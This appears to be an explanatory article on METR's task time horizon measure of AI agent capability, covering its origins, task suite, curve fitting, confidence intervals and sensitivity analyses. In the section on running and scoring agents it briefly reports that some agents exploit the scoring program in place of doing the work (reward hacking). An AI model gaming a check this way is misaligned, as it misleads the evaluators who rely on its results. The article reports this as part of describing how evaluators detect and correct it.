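# The task time horizon as a measure of AI agent capability

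## What a task time horizon is

The task time horizon measures an AI agent's capability by how long tasks take skilled people. An agent's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which its predicted chance of success is 50 percent. An agent with a time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, more often on shorter tasks and less often on longer ones. The two hours refer to the person's working time, and the agent usually works several times faster on the tasks it completes.

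The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR announced it on 19 March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, and Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe the full method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Their chart of each model's time horizon against its release date soon became known well beyond the field. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical re-analysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) recall that the *New York Times* compared the chart to Moore's law, and they credit the chart with helping to start the campaign to slow AI development.

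### Agents, benchmarks and saturation

A language model takes in text and produces text. To do a job with many steps, such as finding and fixing a fault in a program, it also needs software that runs its commands, shows it the results and lets it try again. This software is called a scaffold, and a model together with its scaffold is called an agent. A time horizon is therefore a property of an agent, although published figures are usually labelled with only the model's name. METR chooses a scaffold for each new model by trying it on a small set of practice tasks, separate from those used to measure the time horizon.

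People usually rate models and agents with a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers, normally as a percentage. Percentages work well for ranking systems of similar ability and badly for anything else, because the scale has a floor and a ceiling. A weak model scores close to zero on a hard benchmark, and so does a model half as good. A benchmark is saturated when agents solve nearly all its tasks, so that it no longer separates strong agents. For example, in September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a score of 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9 percent on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3. A far more capable successor could gain almost nothing on either.

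When a benchmark saturates, researchers build a harder one, and its scores have no fixed relation to scores on the old one. Kwa and colleagues saw this as the most serious fault of existing benchmarks. They compared GPT-2 (2019), which could do little more than continue a passage of text, with Claude 3.7 (2025), which could work on software tasks that take people hours. No single test could usefully compare the two, because any test easy enough for GPT-2 to score above zero would be trivial for Claude 3.7. Anyone describing the progress between them had to rely on their own judgment of how hard each successive benchmark was.

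They also complained that many benchmarks consist of artificial problems that nobody would pay to have solved, and that some are skewed by how their questions were chosen. HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, two well-known question sets, leave out questions that the best models could already answer when the sets were made. The remaining questions are ones models happen to be bad at, which makes them an odd basis for comparing models with people.

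### Putting tasks on a scale of human time

METR's remedy was to give every task a length, and to use the time a skilled person needs as that length. Five tasks from the original paper show the range:

- 3 seconds: pick out, from four file names, the one that is a shell script (a file of commands for the computer to run).
- 1 minute: look up a simple fact on Wikipedia.
- 9 minutes: find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation.
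- 56 minutes: write a Python script that converts data files from one format to another, working out the rules of conversion from examples.
- 8 hours: speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for a graphics processor, with a thirtyfold gain as the target.

Kwa and colleagues roughly estimate that the easiest meaningful step of a real software project takes about ten minutes, and that the shortest job that could stand alone as paid work takes about an hour.

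Time horizons put GPT-2 and a current agent on the same scale. GPT-2's time horizon is about 2 seconds, slightly less than the file-name question takes. The time horizon of o3, a model that OpenAI released in April 2025, is about 110 minutes, which is much longer than the data-conversion script takes and much shorter than the trading tool takes. The newsletter Understanding AI makes the same comparison with GPT-5, whose time horizon is around 3 hours, and concludes that GPT-5 could complete tasks 5,400 times "harder" than GPT-2 could. That figure compares the lengths of the tasks, and difficulty may not increase in proportion to length.

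A time horizon also depends less on the mix of tasks than a percentage score does. If METR added a hundred ten-second tasks to its collection, nearly every recent agent's percentage would rise. The agents' time horizons should change much less, because METR estimates how an agent's success changes with task length and finds the length at which it has a 50% chance of success.

For this to work, a task has to be one piece of work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page for its measurements, gives the example of a thousand mathematics problems that take an hour each. METR counts these as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one at the same time. A long task in the intended sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

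### The task suite and the people who time it

METR originally measured time horizons on a fixed suite of 170 tasks in three parts. The largest part was 97 software tasks from HCAST, ranging from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven hard problems in machine-learning research engineering, each rated at eight hours. METR wrote the third part, Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), specifically for the suite. Its 66 single-step tasks took between one and 30 seconds, short enough for models from before 2023 to have some chance of completing them. Most of the suite covered software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Every task came with full instructions and a program that scored the result.

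Human times come from baseliners, skilled professionals whom METR pays to attempt the tasks under timed conditions. They have about five years' experience on average, and most graduated from universities in the world's top hundred. They generally work from the same instructions as the agents and start each task without prior context, as a new hire or a freelancer would. For the original suite, METR collected more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. Only successful attempts count towards a task's human time. On the longer tasks, which come from HCAST and RE-Bench, baseliners succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. METR's researchers estimated the times for 21 HCAST tasks that had no baseline.

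Each agent then attempts each task several times (about eight in the original study, six in later ones). METR fits a curve to each agent's results that predicts its chance of success from the time a human needs for the task. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. The same curve gives time horizons for other success rates, and METR regularly publishes the one for 80 percent.

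### The published figures

On the original suite, the time horizon of the leading models rose from about 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025, doubling about every 207 days, or roughly seven months. METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to the series in December 2025. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the measure's developers, gives that model's time horizon as 4 hours and 50 minutes.

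By then the suite had too few long tasks. METR explained in its *February 2026 progress report* that most of the tasks used in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. An agent with a time horizon of five hours is already near the top of that range. Early in 2026 METR moved to a larger suite of 228 tasks, under the name Time Horizon 1.1, and kept the same method.

The first striking result on the larger suite came in February 2026, when METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours. METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake on 3 March, and two days later Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gave the figure as about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). She warned against taking the number literally. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 19 tasks in the suite had an estimated length of more than eight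 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

A time horizon has no ceiling of 100 percent, but it can still saturate. If an agent solves most of the longest tasks available, the data provide little basis for estimating the task length at which it would start to fail half the time. METR acknowledged this on 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a notice that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." Mythos was still the last point on the plot when Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed the data five months later.

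Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities … are getting harder to measure*, on 20 November 2026, after METR had again extended the task suite. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, some of the new tasks have estimated human completion times far longer than any in the original suite, and others are more open-ended. In one of these, models had to design new tests of AI systems, which METR staff then scored.

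Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes, citing a report in The Information, that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about one working week, or some 40 hours of labour, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about twice as fast as the seven-month doubling time in METR's March 2025 paper. Faisal and Newsroom America both give the original chart's doubling time as four months, which does not match what METR published. The 3.6-month rate fits the older measurements reasonably well, since the increase from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 to 40 hours in September 2026 is between four and five doublings in seventeen months, or about one every four months.

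That calculation uses figures from two different suites, though, and the suites are not interchangeable. Tasks that take humans the same amount of time vary widely in how hard they are for models, so a suite whose tasks happen to be easier for models gives every agent a longer time horizon. The same November 2023 version of GPT-4 has a time horizon of 9 minutes on the original suite and 4 minutes on Time Horizon 1.1. This is one reason METR keeps both series on its site, and a comparison between two agents is safest when both figures come from the same version.

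The source of the human times has also changed. In the original suite, researchers estimated the human time for about one task in eight instead of measuring it. In Time Horizon 1.1, an expert's value replaced the baseliners' on 29 percent of tasks, by Nguyen and Fithian's count. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November 2026 suite are estimates. Timing several professionals on a task that takes each of them a week or more is slow and expensive, and some of them will fail. The newest and longest time horizons therefore rest mainly on judgments of how long people would take, whereas GPT-2's 2 seconds and o3's 110 minutes rested mainly on measured times.

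## Earlier ideas of rating AI by the length of tasks

The idea of describing AI by the length of tasks appeared before METR's work, in a 2016 rule of thumb for executives, a 2020 formula for training compute and a 2023 definition of general AI. Each used "length" for a different quantity, and people still confuse the three.

### Ng's one-second rule

Executives often asked Andrew Ng, then head of AI at the Chinese search company Baidu, what AI could do for them. Ng (2016) answered with a rule of thumb in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now*, an article for *Harvard Business Review*. He wrote that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI could probably automate it then or soon after. His examples were spotting suspicious behaviour on security video, judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, and finding abusive posts online.

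The rule fitted the AI of the time because almost all recent progress had come from supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples to turn an input into a simple response, such as whether a photograph shows people. A photo tagger of this kind needed tens to hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures, so AI still could not do a one-second task if nobody had the data for it. Ng also warned that such tasks are usually part of a larger business process, and that fitting them into it takes more work.

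Like METR's measure, Ng's rule uses the time a person needs for a task, not the time the machine needs, to describe what a machine can do. But Ng did not time anyone doing tasks, and his rule gives no way to compare two systems. It also leaves open whether AI can do tasks that take a person longer than one second.

### Cotra's horizon length

Four years later Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, needed a length of time for a different purpose, forecasting "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses the human brain as a guide to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a model, and then estimates when somebody could afford it.

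Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its performance. This requires feedback, which comes much faster for some kinds of work than for others. When a model is learning to predict the next word, each prediction can be checked immediately, but if it were learning to run a company, it might take years to see whether a decision was good.

Cotra's "effective horizon length" is the average amount of experience a model must process before we can tell, with a given level of confidence, whether a small change to the model helped or hurt. The horizon is longer when feedback is rare or noisy, consequences take time to appear, or the most important cases seldom come up.

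She expressed this amount in "subjective seconds". According to a summary of the report by the research institute Epoch AI, one subjective second is what a person experiences in one second, which for reading is three or four words. A model that reads a thousand times faster than a person gets through a thousand subjective seconds every second.

The horizon then enters a formula for the total computation:

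training computation = F × H × N

- F is the number of arithmetic operations the model performs per subjective second.
- H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds.
- N is the number of horizons' worth of experience that training needs. It grows with the number of parameters, P, as N = K × P^α, and in the example below Cotra uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8.

Her example is a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. Learning a game well takes people hours, so she sets H at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. She assumes a model somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's, with 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ operations per subjective second. N is then 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8, or about 65 billion, so the model needs 65 billion hours of play. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would have cost around $200 million at the optimistic 2020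 price she uses. (Her printed working has 10¹¹ where the parameter count belongs, but her total is the one that 3 billion parameters gives.)

Because H multiplies all the other terms, it can outweigh them. The same model would cost about $65,000 to train with a horizon of one second and about $2 trillion with a horizon of one year.

Cotra thought that a horizon anywhere from a second to several years was plausible for transformative AI, and called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. She split the range into three parts, each spanning a factor of a thousand. The weights in the last column come from Epoch AI's summary. She gave the remaining 35 percent to other ways of estimating the computation and to the chance that all the estimates were too low.

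| Horizon | Range of H | Median H | Median training computation (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 15% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10³⁸ | 20% |

A task's horizon can be much shorter than the task itself. A customer service call lasts a few minutes, but Cotra expected its horizon to be far shorter, because much of what a model must learn is how to produce sensible English word by word, and the right reply often depends only on what the customer has just said. By her figures, a game of Dota 2 takes about 20 minutes, and OpenAI's system beat human players after training with a horizon of about two minutes.

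She based her case for long horizons on evolution. She guessed that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Natural selection probably shaped that ability over many generations, each lasting months or years, so it might take a similar length of experience to tell which of two similar models learns better. But she also listed reasons that shorter horizons might be enough. Human supervisors could reward steps that they know will help later, as parents do with homework. Developers could train short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Skills learned on short problems might also carry over to long ones, as the rules of addition do.

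Researchers have since tested parts of this. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) found that, in fairly artificial environments, the number of training samples needed equalled a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon. Because the fixed amount stays the same, lengthening a short horizon increases the number of samples by less than Cotra's formula predicts. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a review of the evidence for her assumption, found the experiments inconclusive and noted that the horizon of a real task is hard to measure.

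Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blogger's retrospective, praises much of the report's reasoning but no longer finds its central forecast, a date in the 2050s, plausible. This alone does not show that the horizon term was wrong, because the forecast also depended on the price of computation, spending and progress in algorithms.

### Carlsmith's part

Kwa and colleagues credit the biological-anchors framework jointly to Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, who also worked at Open Philanthropy. They cite Carlsmith's 2020 report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, in which he judged that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough. His estimate does not involve the length of tasks.

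Carlsmith's report is connected to task length through Cotra's formula. She used his figure for how often the brain's synapses fire, for example, to judge how often a model would need to use each parameter, which helped her set F and P. The horizon seems to be Cotra's own contribution. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a post by AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, calls her report the first discussion of horizons its authors know of.

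### Ngo's t-AGI

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, came closer to what METR would measure. People often discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work, as if it would arrive on a particular day. Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, proposed a sliding scale instead. A system is a "t-AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time t to do the task. His examples show what each step would require:

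- 1 second: answer trivia questions, recognise objects in pictures, judge whether a sentence is grammatical.
- 1 minute: answer questions about a short text or video, look up facts, do simple jobs on a computer.
- 1 hour: sit exams, write short articles, diagnose patients, give legal opinions.
- 1 day: negotiate business deals, develop new apps, review scientific papers.
- 1 month: found a startup, supervise large projects, make new scientific discoveries.
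- 1 year: basically everything, since people can nearly always break longer projects into parts.

The time limit applies only to the humans, not to the AI, and Ngo expected that if an AI could do a task at all, it could nearly always do it cheaply. He chose time as the scale because staying coherent over a long task is hard even for people, and because a long task takes a language model further from its training data. He also cited Cotra's argument that training on long tasks takes more computation.

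One commenter objected that two tasks of the same length can differ enormously. Summarising a 10,000-page book and spending a month designing a new kind of laser sensor are both one-month tasks. The commenter thought AI would soon manage the summary but that language models would never manage the design, which requires developing a whole set of new concepts. Ngo agreed that AI would not become able to do all one-month tasks at once, but expected the gaps between them to be shorter than people would otherwise think.

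In 2023 he judged that existing systems were 1-second AGIs, were close to being 1-minute AGIs, and were a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs. Asked for a growth rate, he guessed very roughly that t would grow tenfold every year and a half, or double about every five and a half months. Another commenter expected growth to start slowly and then speed up as AI took over more AI research.

Ngo also listed things he thought neural networks would more likely than not do by the end of 2025: design, code and distribute whole apps, do better than most peer reviewers, write award-winning short stories, generate coherent five-minute films, and beat any human at any computer task that takes a typical office worker ten minutes. He thought the best humans would still be ahead at writing novels, carrying out a plan over several days, and making scientific breakthroughs, including new theorems.

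The prediction about apps came true, at least for simple ones, which coding agents were building from written descriptions in 2025. The ten-minute prediction is harder to judge. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours by then, but that was measured at a 50 percent success rate on mostly software tasks, while Ngo's standard was beating every human at every ten-minute task covered by the prediction. Whether several of the other predictions came true depends on who is judging. Ngo mostly expected two years to be enough, but he allowed another nine months because other people would apply different standards. His list of human strengths looked about right at the deadline but was soon out of date. By late 2026, agents were finishing tasks that take a person a working week, and people were no longer better at proving new theorems.

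### METR's results by length of task in 2024

In August 2024, before it had a single figure to summarize results by human time, METR published results on an earlier collection of tasks, grouped by how long people needed to complete them. Agents built on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the best models then available, succeeded more often on the shorter tasks. Overall, they completed about the same share of the tasks as human baseliners could in roughly 30 minutes per task.

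That November, METR published RE-Bench, which later became part of the time-horizon suite. It compared human experts and agents given equal time. With two hours each, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours in total, they scored about twice as high as the agents. The AI Futures Project describes the same pattern, in which people usually do better when given more time on a hard problem, while agents' scores level off.

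Neither result is a time horizon, because success rates by band depend on where the boundaries are set, and the 30-minute figure compares overall totals. In 2025 METR replaced the bands with its fitted curve.

### Three quantities under similar names

| | What the time measures | What it describes | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon length (2020) | Experience needed before feedback shows whether a change helped | A training problem | Whatever the model is learning |
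| t in t-AGI (2023) | Time allowed to human experts, most of whom the AI must beat | An AI system | Most cognitive tasks |
| Time horizon (2025) | Human time at which predicted success is 50 percent | An agent | One suite, mostly software |

METR's time horizon is longer for more capable agents, whereas a longer horizon in Cotra's formula makes a model more expensive to train. In a note for METR (2026), one of the main developers of METR's measure describes the time horizon as an amount of serial human labour.

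METR's time horizon and Ngo's t are easy to confuse, but they measure different things. *What is the t-AGI framework?*, an online explainer, rates the systems of spring 2025 as 1-minute AGIs and applies METR's seven-month doubling time to t. Getting from one minute to one hour takes about six doublings, so 1-hour AGI would arrive in late 2028. Yet o3, released that same spring, already had a time horizon of 110 minutes. The two numbers can both be right, but METR's doubling time applies only to its time horizon.

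Conversely, o3's time horizon of 110 minutes does not make it a 110-minute AGI in Ngo's sense. That would mean o3 outperformed most doctors and lawyers at any diagnosis or legal opinion they could produce in under two hours, and METR had tested no medical or legal work. Kwa and colleagues invite some confusion between time horizons and Ngo's measure, since they chose one month as the target for their forecast partly because of what Ngo wrote about 1-month AGI. But they add in a footnote that a one-month time horizon on software tasks is not 1-month AGI, although they think an agent that reached it might be quite capable in general.

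An agent that can do a two-hour task need not have learned from feedback that came only every two hours, so METR's figure is not a substitute for H in Cotra's formula. Using o3's 110 minutes as H, in place of GPT-2's 2 seconds, would wrongly increase the estimated computation for training a model of the same size by a factor of 3,300. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a 2026 study using puzzles and web navigation, found that agents trained on shorter tasks could often handle longer ones with no further training.

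The two quantities may still be related. The AI Futures Project uses Cotra's idea to suggest that agents struggle with long tasks because developers train them mostly on short exercises that are easy to grade, and cannot have them practise founding a company a billion times. It notes that her definition differs from its own definition of time horizons. This explanation is a hypothesis about what causes METR's results, and the measured time horizons would remain valid even if it were wrong.

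## How a time horizon is calculated

METR calculates an agent's time horizon from a fitted success curve. Several choices made in producing that curve affect the result, most of all for the strongest agents.

### Choosing and grouping the tasks

Time Horizon 1.1 has 66 SWAA tasks, 157 HCAST tasks and five RE-Bench tasks. They are grouped into families of one to 20 similar tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian count 79 families. In one family, the tasks are to make crossword puzzles of different sizes. An agent that can make a small crossword is more likely to make a larger one successfully, so ten tasks from one family provide less information than ten unrelated tasks.

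Kwa and colleagues wrote the SWAA tasks before running any model on them, so that the models' results could not influence which tasks they chose. They started with 71 tasks and dropped the five that more than one baseliner failed. They also made sure that each task in the suite had been completed by at least one person, although some of these people were METR staff or worked under different conditions, and their times do not count as baselines. The original suite has little data for measuring time horizons between 15 seconds and four minutes, because most SWAA tasks take between two and 15 seconds and most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes.

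### From attempts to a human time

HCAST baseliners earn a bonus for completing a task and another for being faster than other baseliners. METR records their screens to prevent cheating. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which means multiplying the times together and taking the nth root, where n is the number of successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

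Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because a few people take far longer than the rest, and because it predicts agents' success better than the ordinary average does. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa estimates that ordinary averages would lengthen the human times by about 25 percent.

Some tasks need different treatment:

- **SWAA:** METR's own employees do these tasks in a web application that stops the clock as soon as they choose an answer. METR's usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to each attempt, which would be far too much for a two-second task.
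- **RE-Bench:** Every task counts as eight hours, because baseliners had a fixed eight hours in which to get the best score they could.
- **Tasks without a usable baseline:** A researcher estimates the time, sometimes with an expert's help, using evidence such as informal test runs and the times for similar tasks.

METR leaves out failed human attempts, although these are often more than half of the attempts on longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues excluded them because they could not afford enough baselines to work out how each task's success rate increases with the time people spend on it. They also thought that many people failed for reasons that do not apply to an agent, such as boredom, an interruption or a lack of the right expertise. The payment scheme also encouraged baseliners to guess or give up early on a hard task and move on to one where they expected to earn more.

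Leaving out failed attempts tends to make tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose four people attempt a task, two finish in three hours, and the other two stop after six hours without finishing. METR would record three hours, although a typical person from this group would need longer. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspected that their figures for the longest tasks were too low.

Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the baseliners, using the same method as for agents. It came to about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. The researchers consider this figure artificially low because of the payment scheme.

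### Running and scoring the agent

An evaluation by METR now takes about a thousand runs, six per task, with limits on time and on the amount of text the model can process. Some agents pass a task by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people review them and correct the scores. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

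The calculation requires every run to be scored as a pass or a fail. SWAA answers are either right or wrong. Some HCAST tasks give partial scores, and the agent passes these if it reaches the target score set for baseliners. On RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score of the people who worked for seven to nine hours. They could use AI tools, so the pass mark may be higher than they could have reached without them.

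GPT-2 cannot take in enough text to work with the scaffold, so Kwa and colleagues gave it zero on every HCAST and RE-Bench task without running it. This was a safe assumption because GPT-3, a much more capable model, had scored zero on all of them.

### Fitting the success curve

METR predicts an agent's chance of success on a task with this formula:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

- p is the predicted chance that the agent completes the task.
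- t is the human time for the task.
- h is the agent's 50 percent time horizon, in the same unit as t.
- β is the slope, which sets how fast the chance of success falls as human time grows.
- log is the natural logarithm.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). It converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and σ(0) is 0.5.

For a task exactly as long as the time horizon, log h and log t are equal, so p is σ(0), or 50 percent. The number inside σ is positive for shorter tasks, which puts p above 50 percent, and negative for longer tasks, which puts p below 50 percent.

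The human times are already known, so the fit only has to find h and β, and METR does this separately for each agent. (Item response theory, the branch of test statistics that inspired the method, would also estimate each task's difficulty from the agents' results. METR uses the logarithm of human time instead.)

The best values of h and β are those that make the agent's actual passes and fails most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. In practice, a computer looks for the h and β that give the highest total when this quantity is added up over all tasks:

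w × (S × log p + (1 − S) × log(1 − p))

Here S is the share of the agent's runs that passed the task, and w is the task's weight, 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. Each task in a family of 16 has a weight of one quarter, so the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks. This is a compromise between counting the family as 16 tasks and counting it as one.

The exact weighting makes little difference. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry found that removing the weights changed the time horizons by less than 10 percent.

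### A worked example

Suppose an agent has a time horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of human time. A 30-minute task is two doublings shorter than the time horizon, so the number inside σ is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, and σ(1.2) is about 0.77. A 480-minute task is two doublings longer, which gives σ(−1.2), or about 0.23.

| Human time | Number inside σ | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.8 | 86% |
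| 30 minutes | 1.2 | 77% |
| 1 hour | 0.6 | 65% |
| 2 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 4 hours | −0.6 | 35% |
| 8 hours | −1.2 | 23% |
| 16 hours | −1.8 | 14% |

The 80 percent time horizon is the value of t for which p is 0.8. Since σ(x) is 0.8 when e^(−x) is 1/4, x must be log 4, or about 1.39. This gives:

β(log h − log t) = log 4

log t = log h − (log 4)/β

t = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The last formula uses a slope for natural logarithms, but the slope in the example is per doubling. Dividing the example's slope by log 2, which is about 0.693, gives a β of 0.87. The 80 percent time horizon is then 120 × (1/4)^(1/0.87), or about 24 minutes.

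Slopes are easy to misuse because authors calculate them with different logarithms. METR's formula for the 80 percent time horizon assumes natural logarithms, while Nguyen and Fithian use logarithms to base 2, which give a slope per doubling of human time. The same curve has a slope of 0.6 per doubling, 0.87 with natural logarithms and 2.0 per tenfold increase. Putting 0.6 straight into METR's formula would give an 80 percent time horizon of 12 minutes instead of 24.

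In the example, the 80 percent time horizon is one fifth of the 50 percent one, which is typical of real agents. In the original study, Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent time horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent ones, which corresponds to slopes from 0.69 to 0.54 per doubling.

Both time horizons come from the same h and β, so the 80 percent figure is not an independent measurement. Kwa points out in a note for METR that an agent's 80 percent time horizon can even fall if the agent gets better only at very long tasks, because the fitted curve becomes flatter. Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve when there are enough tasks to fit one, and describes the 80 percent figure as something of an afterthought.

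### The confidence interval

If METR had happened to choose other tasks, the time horizon would have been different. METR estimates by how much with a bootstrap, which creates many imitation data sets by drawing at random from the real one. Each imitation is made in three steps:

1. Draw as many families as the suite has, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some families appear twice or more and others not at all.
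2. Draw tasks in the same way within each of these families.
3. Draw runs in the same way within each of these tasks.

METR then recalculates the weights, fits the curve again and records the time horizon. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times. The 95 percent confidence interval leaves out the lowest and highest 2.5 percent of the results. Reproducing all of METR's figures takes about 300,000 curve fits, which is one reason METR has kept the curve simple.

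Drawing only new runs would make the interval much too narrow, because an agent's runs on the same task usually end the same way. Nguyen and Fithian found that all the runs agreed in 83 percent of agent-task pairs. If the runs were independent and each succeeded with the probability the curve predicts, they would all agree in only about 60 percent of pairs. A seventh run on an old task would therefore add little information, much less than a task from a new family would.

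For most earlier agents, the interval ran from about half the estimate to about double it. It has since become wider and less symmetrical. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was nearly five hours and the interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end is especially uncertain because the suite has few tasks longer than eight hours and none longer than 30.

An easier task suite lengthens every agent's time horizon, so agents share much of the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. The ratio between two agents' time horizons is therefore somewhat more certain than either time horizon alone.

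The bootstrap accounts for the choice of tasks and random variation between runs, but it treats the human times as exact and the shape of the curve as correct. Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty and tested the other assumptions mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest time horizon.

### How the shape of the curve affects the result

METR's calculation originally included a regularization term, a penalty on steep slopes. Statisticians often use such penalties to stop a model from following random variation in the data too closely. Here the penalty was a mistake that made every agent's curve too flat.

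Flattening the curve lengthens a strong agent's time horizon and shortens a weak agent's. A strong agent passes most of the suite, so its curve reaches 50 percent only near the long end of the data, and a flatter curve reaches it at an even longer task length. A weak agent's curve reaches 50 percent among the shortest tasks, and flattening moves that point to even shorter ones.

The correction in March 2026 reduced the 50 percent time horizons of recent agents by up to 20 percent, and Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 to 12 hours. The correction generally raised 80 percent time horizons.

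Failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve. The logistic function predicts almost certain success on tasks far shorter than the time horizon, such as 99.9 percent for a three-second task in the worked example. Agents sometimes fail such tasks anyway, and these failures strongly influence a maximum likelihood fit. A failure on a task with a predicted success of 99.9 percent lowers the total log-likelihood by 6.9, ten times as much as a failure on one with a predicted success of 50 percent. The best fit is therefore a flatter curve, which predicts more failures on easy tasks and also falls more slowly as tasks get long.

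Barry measured the effect by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into passes. Its 50 percent time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 percent time horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. Better results on easy tasks can therefore lower the headline 50 percent figure even when results on hard tasks stay the same. Among the agents tested, only Opus 4.6 showed a large drop, probably because its time horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

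Barry also tried 11 other ways of fitting the data. Some allow for occasional failures on easy tasks, for example by never predicting a success rate above 99.5 percent. Others use a different S-shaped curve or, like a moving average of the success rate, assume no particular shape. One uses a Weibull curve, which comes from the study of how long people or machines survive. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods gave 50 percent time horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80 percent time horizons that differed by a factor of two. For recent agents generally, these methods lowered the 50 percent time horizon by up to 35 percent and as much as doubled the 80 percent time horizon.

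Barry compared the methods by removing an agent's results on one family of tasks, fitting the curve to the rest, and checking how well it predicted the missing results. Across all families and agents, a logistic curve with the same slope for every agent predicted best. METR's version, which has a separate slope for each agent, did slightly worse, and several other methods came close to it. This is some reason to prefer the shared slope, which reduces Opus 4.6's time horizon to a little over eight hours, but it does not show that METR's curve is badly wrong.

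### How a few tasks can change the result

METR keeps most of its tasks private so that developers cannot train models on them, but 34 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 are public. Leaving these out changes most agents' 50 percent time horizons by no more than 5 to 10 percent, but Barry found a 40 percent drop for Opus 4.6, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of this drop comes from RE-Bench, whose five tasks are all public. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had passed between 0 and 50 percent of its runs, while Opus 4.6 passed every run on three and 86 percent on the fourth. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 also does especially well on other tasks that, like those in RE-Bench, involve making a program or model perform better.

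The scores therefore seem genuine. But a handful of eight-hour tasks of one kind added nearly five hours to the model's time horizon, because the suite has so few other tasks of that length.

### How errors in the human times affect the result

Human times are much less exact than the formula treats them as being. By comparing people who had completed the same task, Barry estimated that 80 percent of individual baseline times are within a factor of about three of the task's true length. Researchers' estimates are a little less accurate, with 80 percent within a factor of four. Averaging reduces the error, and by the same calculation, 80 percent of geometric means of four successful baselines are within a factor of about 1.6.

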